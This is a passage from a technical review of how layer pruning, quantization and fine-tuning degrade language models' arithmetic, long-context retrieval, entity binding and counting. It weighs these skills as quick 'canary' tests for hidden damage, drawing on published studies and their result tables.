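Repetition is also the main alternative explanation for the failures in mathematics. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) describes models with one or two layers removed that repeatedly checked the same wrong candidates after finding the right one. Shrestha and colleagues counted repeated four-token sequences to see whether repetition explained their results. Repetition didn't explain them, since the text was mostly as fluent as before around the sharp drops in Qwen's and Llama's scores. Mistral without its 24th layer rambled on after giving a valid answer,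 but its scores didn't drop.

The pruned models' solutions contained simple calculation errors. One model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then gave 32 × 6 as 364. To test calculation alone, the researchers used 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, all with one-digit answers. The models did not write out solutions. The researchers ranked the digits 0 to 9 by their probability as the first token of the answer and counted a problem as correct if the right digit ranked first. In Llama, removing layers near the middle cut accuracy sharply, and removing the same layers also did the most damage on GSM8K.

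Programming also depends on exact structure, since one bracket of the wrong kind makes a program invalid. Qwen made many more bracket errors without its 23rd layer. In a separate test, the researchers removed a quarter of Qwen's layers and gave it 200 lines of Python that each lacked only the final closing bracket. Accuracy fell from 85% to 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among the three kinds of bracket.

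Pruning can affect mathematics more than easier tasks even when the model doesn't have to write out an answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compares two multiple-choice tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing layers reduced accuracy on MathQA, a test of mathematical problems, across more of the network than it did on HellaSwag, although the drops were moderate, up to about six points for early layers.

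### How much retraining restores

Developers normally retrain a model after pruning it. Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from each of the three models, had the intact version answer a large set of prompts, and trained the pruned version on those answers. On the one-digit arithmetic test, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% after retraining.

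They then made recovery on GSM8K as easy as they could by updating all the weights and training on nearly 54,000 solutions to the benchmark's own training problems. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%, but more than half of the solutions in its training data were wrong. The scores after retraining are the highest each model reached on the test questions at any point in training, so they are slightly inflated.

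Pruned models can do better than this, however. Llama, also with eight layers removed, scored 60.1% on GSM8K after training on general instructions, higher than after training on GSM8K itself. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a Mistral model with seven layers removed to 28.5%.

More training does not always restore arithmetic. Minitron's developers removed half the layers of a Llama model, then trained it on about 94 billion more tokens. The original model solved 58% of the one-digit problems and the pruned one solved 13%, and more fine-tuning did not restore the lost accuracy. The comparison is rough because Minitron's developers pruned and trained it differently, and they report better results after additional training stages.

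Arithmetic is a useful canary only if it reveals damage that the usual benchmarks miss. The study's scores can be used to compare arithmetic with MMLU for four models that lost about a quarter of their layers and were then trained on the intact model's answers to general instructions. The fourth model is Gemma-2-2B. The percentages below are the share of the intact model's score that each pruned model retained.

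| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 33% |

In three of the models, word problems reveal serious damage that MMLU mostly misses. Qwen's scores on the two tests fell by about the same share, so MMLU would have revealed the damage just as clearly. The study's averages obscure this because they combine MMLU with six other multiple-choice tests and don't subtract the score expected from chance. By that measure, Qwen kept about 80% of its original score.

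Math tests also failed to reveal some damage. Removing Llama's last two layers and retraining it left the model with 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. Even removing the two layers that changed the model's internal vectors least left it with only 73% of its score on MBPP+, another programming test, compared with 93% on GSM8K. After mild pruning, a programming test would have revealed damage earlier than a math test.

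### Do wrong sums explain the wrong answers?

The one-digit test gives the model no chance to ramble, lose its place or build on an earlier mistake, so pruning must have damaged something the model needs to produce the right digit immediately. A comparison on Qwen supports this. When the model had to choose a single digit, its accuracy fell from 96% to 37% after pruning and recovered to 74% after retraining. When it could write a free-form answer to the same problems, the figures were 80%, 22% and 59%. Guessing would score about 10% on the single-digit version and close to zero on the free-form version. After correcting for guessing, the pruned model keeps 31% of the original skill in the single-digit format and 28% in the free-form format, and the retrained model has 74% in both. Writing out the answer made the problems harder for every version of the model but barely changed the share of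 the skill lost to pruning.

The main evidence that arithmetic errors cause the GSM8K failures is that removing the same layers damages both arithmetic and GSM8K performance. This isn't conclusive, because both would also suffer if those layers did something more general that they need, such as keeping track of which number belongs where. A more direct test would be to give the pruned model a calculator. If its GSM8K score returned to normal, arithmetic was the problem.

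An audit of wrong answers suggests that arithmetic was only part of the problem. Shrestha and colleagues drew 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one, and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify them. Logic errors made up 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's. Answers with only arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23, and those with both kinds rose from 1 to 5. The rest were in the wrong format.

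These shares have to be multiplied by each model's failure rate, because the pruned model fails far more often. The intact Qwen gets about 11 of every 100 GSM8K questions wrong, and the pruned and retrained one about 71. By the audit's shares, about 40 of the 60 extra failures are errors of logic, which would have happened even if the model had calculated perfectly, and about 15 are errors of arithmetic alone. These figures are rough because they come from samples of 100, but the gap between them is large.

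A canary skill can be useful even if losing it doesn't cause the other failures. If removing the same layers damages both arithmetic and logic, a quick arithmetic test could indicate that the model has become worse at word problems. The link would then hold only for interventions that damage both, and the evidence for it comes from removing layers.

### Quantized reasoning models

Quantization spreads smaller errors over the whole network. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In four Qwen models trained on reasoning output from the larger DeepSeek-R1, storing the weights in four bits with AWQ lowered the average score on five benchmarks by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. At three bits, the loss ranged from 3.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model to 16.6 points for the smallest.

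The damage depended heavily on how hard the task was. These are the results of the seven-billion-parameter model on the four tests that require a written answer. MATH-500 and AIME both consist of competition math problems, but AIME's are much harder. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Test | 16 bits | 3 bits (AWQ) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4% | 89.0% | 97% |
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 95% |
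| LiveCodeBench | 35.5% | 25.4% | 72% |
| AIME | 45.0% | 30.0% | 67% |

Accuracy on simple word problems was the last to fall. GSM8K is so easy for a strong reasoning model that noise rarely changes the answer, and a canary made of easy sums would probably miss damage for the same reason. The training method may matter too. At three bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while a model of the same size that learned from DeepSeek-R1 lost 10. But this is a single pair of models, and other differences between them could explain the gap.

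Models that don't reason at length can lose more, even at four bits. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, GPTQ cut the smallest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 24.0% to 7.2%, but the seven-billion-parameter model's only from 72.5% to 69.6%. The paper also reports losses of up to 100% on AIME, but these can amount to only a few problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved three of the 90 problems before quantization and none afterwards.

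The quantization method affected whether mathematics declined more than other skills. After correcting for chance, the smallest Qwen model quantized to four bits with GPTQ retained 61% of its GSM8K performance and 64% of its performance on the easy half of the ARC science exam. With AWQ, also at four bits, it retained 62% on GSM8K and 99% on the science questions.

At very low precision, developers may have to train a model with the rounding in place, as *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) explains. The stated number of bits can also understate how much storage a model needs. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a nominally two-bit version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that still solved 20 of 40 competition problems, compared with 26 for the four-bit version. The two-bit version took up 7.23 bits per weight, including the tables needed to decode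 the weights.

### What kinds of mistakes quantization adds

Li and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes into four types. A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of the problem or the principle behind it. A method error is the wrong choice of procedure or a misapplied formula. An execution error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, and a reasoning error is a gap in the logic between steps. Five language models judged each wrong solution, and people settled disagreements. The automatic labels matched the final human judgment in 97.2% of 9,908 cases.

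The researchers classified every wrong answer from the intact models, but only new errors from the quantized ones, on problems that the intact version had solved. The table pools their counts for all seven models. The four-bit column combines AWQ and GPTQ, and the eight-bit column is for SmoothQuant, which stores both the weights and the internal vectors in eight bits.

| Type of first error | Intact models | New at 8 bits | New at 4 bits |
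|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 61% | 59% | 62% |
| Method | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| Execution | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 12% | 2% | 1% |

Most of the new errors after quantization were conceptual, although the shares of method and execution errors rose. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quantization mainly harms procedure and calculation.

Reasoning errors nearly disappear partly because each solution is labeled only for its first mistake. Suppose an intact model calculates correctly but draws a false conclusion in step 6, while the quantized model makes a slip in step 2 and then draws the same false conclusion. The first solution counts as a reasoning error and the second as an execution error, although both contain the same faulty reasoning. Reasoning errors tend to come late in a solution, so any increase in early slips will hide them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this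 and found such hidden errors when they read individual solutions.

The choice of problems may also account for much of the shift. The intact models' errors come from problems that were too hard for them, while the new errors come from problems they could solve, so the new errors would naturally include more slips and fewer gaps in logic, with or without damage. The eight-bit results support this explanation. SmoothQuant left the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged on GSM8K and MATH, yet the model failed 369 problems that it had solved before, so it must have gained nearly as many elsewhere. Across all the models, eight-bit quantization mostly did little harm, but the new errors show nearly the same mixture of types as those of the four-bit models, some of which got much worse. Two of the seven eight-bit rows are identical, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving them out barely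 changes the shares. A larger share of execution errors is therefore weak evidence that quantization damages arithmetic in particular.

Light retraining repaired some of the four-bit models. Li and colleagues cut off each faulty solution at its first wrong step, had a larger model finish it correctly, and trained the quantized model to prefer the correct version. With as few as 332 examples, the MATH-500 score of a four-bit Llama-3.2-3B rose from 29.6% to 36.8%. The intact model had scored 32.4%, so the training must have taught the model something new as well as repairing it. The smallest Qwen model did not recover on GSM8K. With AWQ, it scored 27.9% before the training and 26.4% after, compared with 43.0% for the intact version.

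Lotfi and colleagues counted abandoned correct solutions separately, whereas Li and colleagues' judges would have had to classify them by whatever went wrong first. Making hesitation words less likely raised the GSM8K score of the smallest model, quantized to three bits with AWQ, from 63.5% to 69.5%, compared with 84.2% before quantization. On MATH-500, the model regained 14.2 of the 38.6 points it had lost. The same adjustment raised the unquantized model's scores by less than one point. The adjustment therefore recovered roughly a third of the lost points without repairing the model's ability to calculate.

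## Retrieval from long contexts

A retrieval test is as easy to automate as an arithmetic test. A program can generate a long document, hide a fact in it and check whether the model finds it. Researchers also understand how retrieval works better than they understand most other candidate skills, because a small share of attention heads does much of the copying from the document.

### The needle test and its successors

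In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023, the tester inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. One common needle is the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The tester repeats this with texts of different lengths and the needle at different depths.

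Many models now pass the basic needle test almost perfectly, so it can no longer reveal mild damage. *RDKV* (2026) lists harder versions from RULER. In multi-key tests, the text contains decoy needles with other labels, so the model must also keep track of which value belongs to which label, an ability called binding. Other tests ask for several needles at once, for a value that passes through a chain of variables, or for the most frequent words in the text. OneRuler extends the needle test to 26 languages and includes texts with no needle, where the model must report that the answer is missing. NoCha tests reasoning about whole novels. The model judges two similar claims about a book, one true and one false, and scores only if it gets both right.

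### How a retrieval head works

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much the current token should draw on an earlier one, the head compares the current query q with the earlier key k:

e = (q · k) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The head turns these match scores into weights that add up to one, with each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. It then adds up the values multiplied by their weights, so the queries and keys determine how much each value contributes to the output.

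Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for heads that copy the needle into the answer. For each token the model wrote, they looked up the input token to which a head gave the most weight. The head earned credit if that token was inside the needle and was the same as the one the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is

retrieval score = needle tokens copied by the head / all tokens in the needle

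A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They defined a retrieval head as one with an average score of at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Chat-tuned versions of a model, and versions trained to read longer texts, mostly used the same retrieval heads as the original.

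### What happens when the heads are removed

A high score shows that a head attends to the needle, but doesn't show that the model depends on that head. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less.

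With fewer heads removed, the models found only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more removed, they invented fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Mistral-7B also became up to 23.1% worse at answering questions about recent news articles. Its answers on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed when it had to answer immediately, but they got much worse when it reasoned in writing, which requires it to look back at the question and its own earlier steps. This suggests that a retrieval failure may predict failures in written reasoning.

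In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues extended the experiments to models that read both text and images. A model can't copy words out of a photograph, so they measured how much attention the evidence received from the question's tokens, then subtracted the amount it received when the question was just "N/A". In Qwen3-VL-8B, switching off the heads they found cut the score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%. Switching off random heads also lowered the score substantially, to 32.2%, so the contrast is less clear than in 2024.

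Which heads ranked highest for text retrieval also depended partly on text length. Only 71% of the top heads that Li and colleagues found in texts of 8,000 tokens were still in the top group at 128,000 tokens. A canary test that uses short texts would therefore miss damage to some of the heads that matter in long ones. However, switching off the heads found at 8,000 tokens still cut text retrieval to 9.1% in texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

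Models also differ in how much they rely on a few retrieval heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their own answers over those of a copy without retrieval heads. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on a set of long-context tasks from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B, whose retrieval is spread over more heads, gained less than one point, and it did slightly better in a control where the copy lacked random heads instead. A canary that relies on fragile retrieval heads may therefore be more sensitive in some models than in others.

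Switching off selected heads shows what would happen if they failed. It doesn't show how often quantization, editing or fine-tuning makes them fail.

### Comparing models at the same length

Undamaged models also lose accuracy as texts get longer. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to one million tokens, and retrieval was among the skills that declined most. On a test with eight needles, GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 across texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but 47.3 across texts of up to a million.

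A calculation shows how this can happen without any damage. Suppose the needle's match score is 12 and every other token's is 0. The needle then gets e¹²/(e¹² + n) of a head's attention, where n is the number of other tokens. That is 95% in a text of 8,000 tokens but only 56% in one of 128,000, because each irrelevant token takes a little. If an intervention lowers the needle's score to 11, its share falls by 7 points to 88% in the short text, and by 24 points to 32% in the long one. Real match scores vary far more, but the example shows why length and damage can both lower a retrieval score, and why they can reinforce each other.

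To separate the two, a developer has to run the original and the altered model on the same texts. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) provides a real case. As a model reads, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which developers often quantize to save memory. The paper gives these scores for Qwen3-8B on questions about a passage hidden in a longer text, with the cache at 16 bits and with a crude four-bit version:

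| | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit cache | 73% | 60% |
| 4-bit cache | 43% | 16% |
| Retention | 59% | 27% |

At 8,000 tokens, quantization lowered the score by 44 points. Comparing the four-bit score at 8,000 tokens with the 16-bit score at 4,000 would overstate the loss as 57 points, because the 16-bit version itself lost 13 points when the text doubled in length. But retention also fell by more than half at the longer length, so the longer test was more sensitive to the damage. *LinQuant* (2026) likewise used matched prompts and found that a quantized model fell further behind the original at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000, especially when the text contained several labels.

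Matched texts also allow a more precise statistical test. McNemar's test uses only the texts on which one model succeeds and the other fails, and compares how often each model is the one that succeeds. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, the original model alone succeeds on 12 and the altered model alone succeeds on 2. If the intervention had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

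However, the original model must be able to do the task. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) used McNemar's test on texts with ten needles. At 8,000 tokens, the original model and the one with quantized attention each found all ten in 39% of 100 trials. At 128,000 tokens, the original scored 0%, so the paper left that length out.

### Long contexts under quantization

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals on RULER, OneRuler and NoCha. The models were Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. Two of the quantization methods used eight bits (GPTQ and FP8, a floating-point format) and three used four (AWQ, GPTQ and BNB-nf4, the default four-bit format in some popular software). The needle tests, RULER and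 OneRuler, used texts of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and NoCha used novels of up to 128,000 tokens.

Eight-bit models did almost as well as the originals. At four bits, average accuracy on the two needle benchmarks fell by up to 16 points in the longer texts. The loss grew with length, reaching up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. Averaged over all tasks, including two writing tests, scores fell by 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4. The text used to guide the rounding also matters. Sung, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *RSQ*, gave priority to the tokens that receive the most attention and gained up to 3.0 points on long-context benchmarks over a similar method that treats all tokens alike.

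Four-bit models lost 2.1 to 4.6 points on OneRuler's English texts. With BNB-nf4, they lost 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with few online resources, such as Swahili and Tamil. These averages cover only five models. One of them, Llama-3.1 70B, lost 59 points on OneRuler with BNB-nf4, which alone would lower a five-model average by about 12 points. Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same method. The language gap under BNB-nf4 may therefore come mostly from Llama-3.1 70B.

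The original models averaged about 30% on NoCha, where guessing would score 25%. That is about 7% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and Wang and Bagci require 40% before they include a test. NoCha scores had little room to fall, so their smaller drop compared with needle scores isn't evidence that reasoning over long texts is more robust.

Retrieval was a more sensitive test than the writing tasks in this study. Four-bit quantization lowered the factual accuracy of short biographies by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. However, retrieval missed some damage. Llama-3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on NoCha with eight-bit GPTQ but had no comparable loss on RULER or OneRuler. FP8 barely affected retrieval, but when the models wrote stories, it lowered the share of instructions they followed by 1.8 points.

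Mekala and colleagues suggest that the losses in long texts may come from rounding errors in the position encoding, but they didn't test this. These models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that grow with the position, so that a match score reflects the distance between two tokens. Small errors in the angles could build up over a long text. This explanation seems incomplete, because the four-bit methods round only the weights, and the quantized models calculate positions with the same 16-bit precision as the originals. Noisier queries and keys could produce the same pattern without any error in the angles, because the relevant token would be harder to pick out among the larger number of irrelevant tokens in a longer text.

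### Damage and repair in models of different sizes

When a retrieval head fails, other parts of the model can make up for some of the loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using short unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping together and John hands someone a drink, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". They tracked the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, where a logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

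Retrieval heads widen this margin by attending to "Mary". Copy-suppression heads narrow it, because they lower the score of a name that the model is about to repeat from the text. The effect of damage on the margin can be split up as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the contribution that the damaged heads lose, and H is the harm that remains at the output. R is the repair that results from the copy-suppression heads subtracting less. B is the net repair by all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and N is a small effect of the model's final rescaling step.

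The researchers tested six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. They switched off or weakened enough retrieval heads in each to remove a contribution of about 0.8 logits. These are the average results on 2,000 new sentences, in logits:

| Parameters | Lost (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Rescaling (N) | Harm left (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
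| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models recovered fully and ended with slightly wider margins than before. The 12-billion-parameter model retained 68% of the damage.

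Part of the reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers and correct this later, while large models build up the answer more steadily. Suppression can't be the whole explanation, because it contributed almost nothing to the repair at 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, where other attention heads accounted for nearly all of it.

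Such backup heads still responded in the largest model. When the researchers stopped the main ones from adjusting, the harm grew by 0.30 logits, although the net repair by all the remaining heads was only 0.07 logits. Some heads may have cancelled out others' repairs, but the researchers didn't test this.

Quantization produced a similar trend. The researchers rounded only the retrieval heads' weights to four bits and measured how much of the lost contribution reached the output. The share rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily, and from 41% to 98% in OPT, an older family of models. When they pruned half of all heads, repair declined with size only if the pruning happened to remove many of the top retrieval heads. Random pruning showed no clear trend.

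This need not contradict the usual finding that larger models tolerate quantization better, which Zhou, Cao and colleagues also found in their experiments with Qwen3. Those experiments fixed the number of bits and let the amount of damage vary, whereas Gupta and colleagues fixed the amount of damage as closely as they could and measured how much of it the models failed to repair. Suppose four-bit rounding causes a loss of 1.0 logit in a small model's retrieval heads and 0.3 in a large model's. If 55% of the loss remains in the small model and 91% in the large one, the large model repairs less but is still harmed less, losing 0.27 logits compared with 0.55 in the small model.

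Ordinary quantization also differs from the Pythia experiments because it rounds the whole model, including the parts that would compensate for the damage. Benchmark scores depend on the number of wrong answers, whereas the Pythia experiments measured lost margin. The largest model's original margin was about 4.3 logits, so losing 0.58 would seldom change the answer. The sentences were also short, so the results don't show that larger models lose more of their ability to search long documents. But they give developers a reason not to assume that a compression method that works on a small model will also work on a larger one. The collapse of Llama-3.1 70B under BNB-nf4 is another reason, although nobody has traced it to retrieval heads.

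### Fine-tuning on short texts

Fine-tuning on short texts does not necessarily damage long-context retrieval, even though it gives the model no practice at looking far back. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes ProLong, an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers first trained on 40 billion tokens in texts of up to 512,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on chat conversations that averaged 1,200 tokens. The finished model scored 98.8% on recall tests at 128,000 tokens.

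Adding artificial long examples to the chat data lowered ProLong's average on long-context tasks, from 55.7 with short conversations alone to 54.1 when 1% of the data was long and 43.3 when half of it was. All three versions were fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't rule out a small loss from fine-tuning itself. The result may also depend on the heavy long-context training that came before fine-tuning.

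*When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval heads in versions of the same base model tuned on short chats and on long documents. The active heads were largely the same, but the total retrieval score was lower after tuning on short chats (15.39) than on long documents (16.94). Training on short texts can even help, as in the experiments of Ma and Okazaki, where prompts averaged 64 tokens and answers 495. In a wider survey of fine-tuned models, performance on tasks with 32,000 tokens of text also stayed mostly stable.

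Whether fine-tuning damages long-context retrieval can depend on the content of the training data. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues studied hybrid models, which keep ordinary attention in only a few layers and compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory in the rest. They trained HypeNet-9B on written solutions to math problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 15.3% to 62.3%, but its score on a moderately hard needle test at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. It still scored 100% on the easiest needle test, so using only that test as a canary would not have revealed the damage. Training the same model on general instructions instead raised its score on the harder test to 78.4%.

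The researchers argue that each step of a written solution depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training adjusts queries and keys for nearby text. They tested this by putting the old query and key weights back into the ordinary attention layers, without retraining. On the hardest needle test, where math training had cut the score from 52.0% to 22.8%, the old weights raised it to 42.6%. The GSM8K score fell only from 62.3% to 59.3%. But a smaller HypeNet improved on the hardest needle test, from 75.2% to 91.4%, after training on a different set of written reasoning.

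A model can also fail a retrieval test because of the way the tester formats the prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, and most missed more of the needle than their base versions did. The researchers then removed the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Llama-2-13B-Chat missed 7.9% of the needle's keywords with the template and 4.2% without it. Across the models, performance recovered without the template and sometimes exceeded that of the base version. The models could still retrieve the needle, but the template made them pay less attention to the user's text.

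## Binding and counting

Binding is keeping track of which property belongs to which entity. If a passage mentions several people or objects, a model needs this skill to answer correctly even after finding the right passage. Counting requires the model to take every item into account, because no single item contains the answer. Neither skill requires outside knowledge, and a developer can make tests of both harder by adding one item at a time.

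### How a model follows a swap

A simple binding prompt might read: "Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Swap the contents of R and S. What is in Box R?" The answer is the sock. Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts like this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* to study how four Gemma and Llama models track such changes.

Before the swap, the model must link each box to its object. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with vectors called binding identifiers. The model adds one identifier to its internal representations of both "Box R" and "rabbit", and a different one to those of "Box S" and "sock". When a question mentions Box R, the model selects the object with the same identifier.

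The model could then relabel the boxes as soon as it reads the swap instruction, so that Box R and the sock match. Or it could keep the original labels and apply the swap only when it answers, by replacing R's identifier with S's and fetching the matching object. To find out which, Oh and Demberg ran a model on two prompts that differed in one detail, copied internal vectors from one run into the other, and checked how the answer changed. Copying them at the end of the swap sentence had a limited effect, and only on questions about one box. Copying them where the answer begins had a stronger effect on questions about all three boxes, so the models seem to apply the swap mainly when they answer.

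Some attention heads act as pointers in this process, selecting a position in the text without carrying the object itself. Oh and Demberg showed this in Gemma-2-9B with a second prompt whose answer was the first object in the list. They copied the heads' attention patterns from that prompt into the original one, where the first object, the rabbit, was the wrong answer. The rabbit's logit rose by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had the same order but different objects, and the logit of its answer, an egg, rose by only 0.26.

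In the same model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to pick the right object 89% of the time. The whole model was always right, and random groups of 38 heads were right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three objects. As with retrieval heads, this reliance on a few heads is the main reason to expect binding to be fragile, but the search may have missed heads that could serve as backups.

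Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using seven boxes that gain, lose and exchange objects. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors, on CodeLlama-13B. Just before the answer, probes could tell whether an object was in the box being asked about nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object mentioned were right less than 30% of the time, against 12% for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant changes once it knows which box the question is about, instead of keeping a current record of all seven as it reads.

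### Errors that a shortcut predicts

This method leads to a shortcut when an instruction removes an object. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama attaches a "removed" tag to the object, which makes the model less likely to name that object in any box. Erasing the tag at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, while erasing the corresponding signal at the box number had no effect. The shortcut works on the standard version of the test because each object appears in only one box.

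Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of prompt on which global removal should give a wrong answer, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | The hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill. Remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | Includes the pill | 56% | 27% |
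| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | Includes the peach | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures on the first two kinds of prompt. On the third kind, it restored the object in 24% of failures in CodeLlama and 50% in Llama, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. The larger model scored nearly perfectly on the third kind, so global removal can't fully describe how it handles these instructions.

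Most of these prompts are poorly suited as canary items because the intact models already fail them too often. The hat prompt is also a little unfair, since it tells the model to remove something from a box that doesn't contain it. The peach prompt on Llama-3.1-70B is more promising. If an intervention weakened whatever lets the larger model override the tag, errors could rise from 1% towards CodeLlama's 62%, though nobody seems to have tested this.

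*Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models, including large ones such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, often failed when a single word had to carry links to two different entities, although most were nearly perfect on simpler control sentences. A model can score up to 75% on the two-link test by tracking only one of the links and guessing the other.

### How many pairs a model can hold

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many entity-task pairs a model can keep apart. The prompt assigns a one-word task to each of K entities, sometimes followed by irrelevant text, and the model must then name one entity's task. With 25 possible tasks, chance accuracy is 4%. A model's capacity is the number of pairs at which its recall falls halfway from its single-pair score to chance.

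Across 11 models with up to three billion parameters, capacity grew roughly with the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size multiplied capacity by about 1.8. In a coarser test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity followed size less closely. Capacities ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure, with a median of 3 for models built with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6, although the largest had 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. The two tests can also give very different results for the same model. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 pairs on the coarser test and 38 on the finer one, so a developer would have to use exactly the same test before and after an intervention.

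Measured capacity also depends on the baseline. When Ravulapalli and Chadha inserted 256 tokens of irrelevant text, capacity fell by almost half measured against the model's original single-pair score, but hardly at all against the new, lower one. Damage to a model could have the same effect. In a hypothetical example, an intact model recalls a single pair 95% of the time and the damaged version 70%. Halfway to chance is 49.5% from the original score and 37% from the damaged model's score. If the damaged model's recall drops to 49.5% at 8 pairs and to 37% at 16, its capacity is 8 by the original baseline and 16 by the new one. Only the first figure reflects the damage to single-pair recall.

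### Where exact counting breaks down

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of one repeated item, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked for the number of items. They tried every length in ascending order and counted only the exact number as correct. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it is right more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can accept grew about 80-fold.

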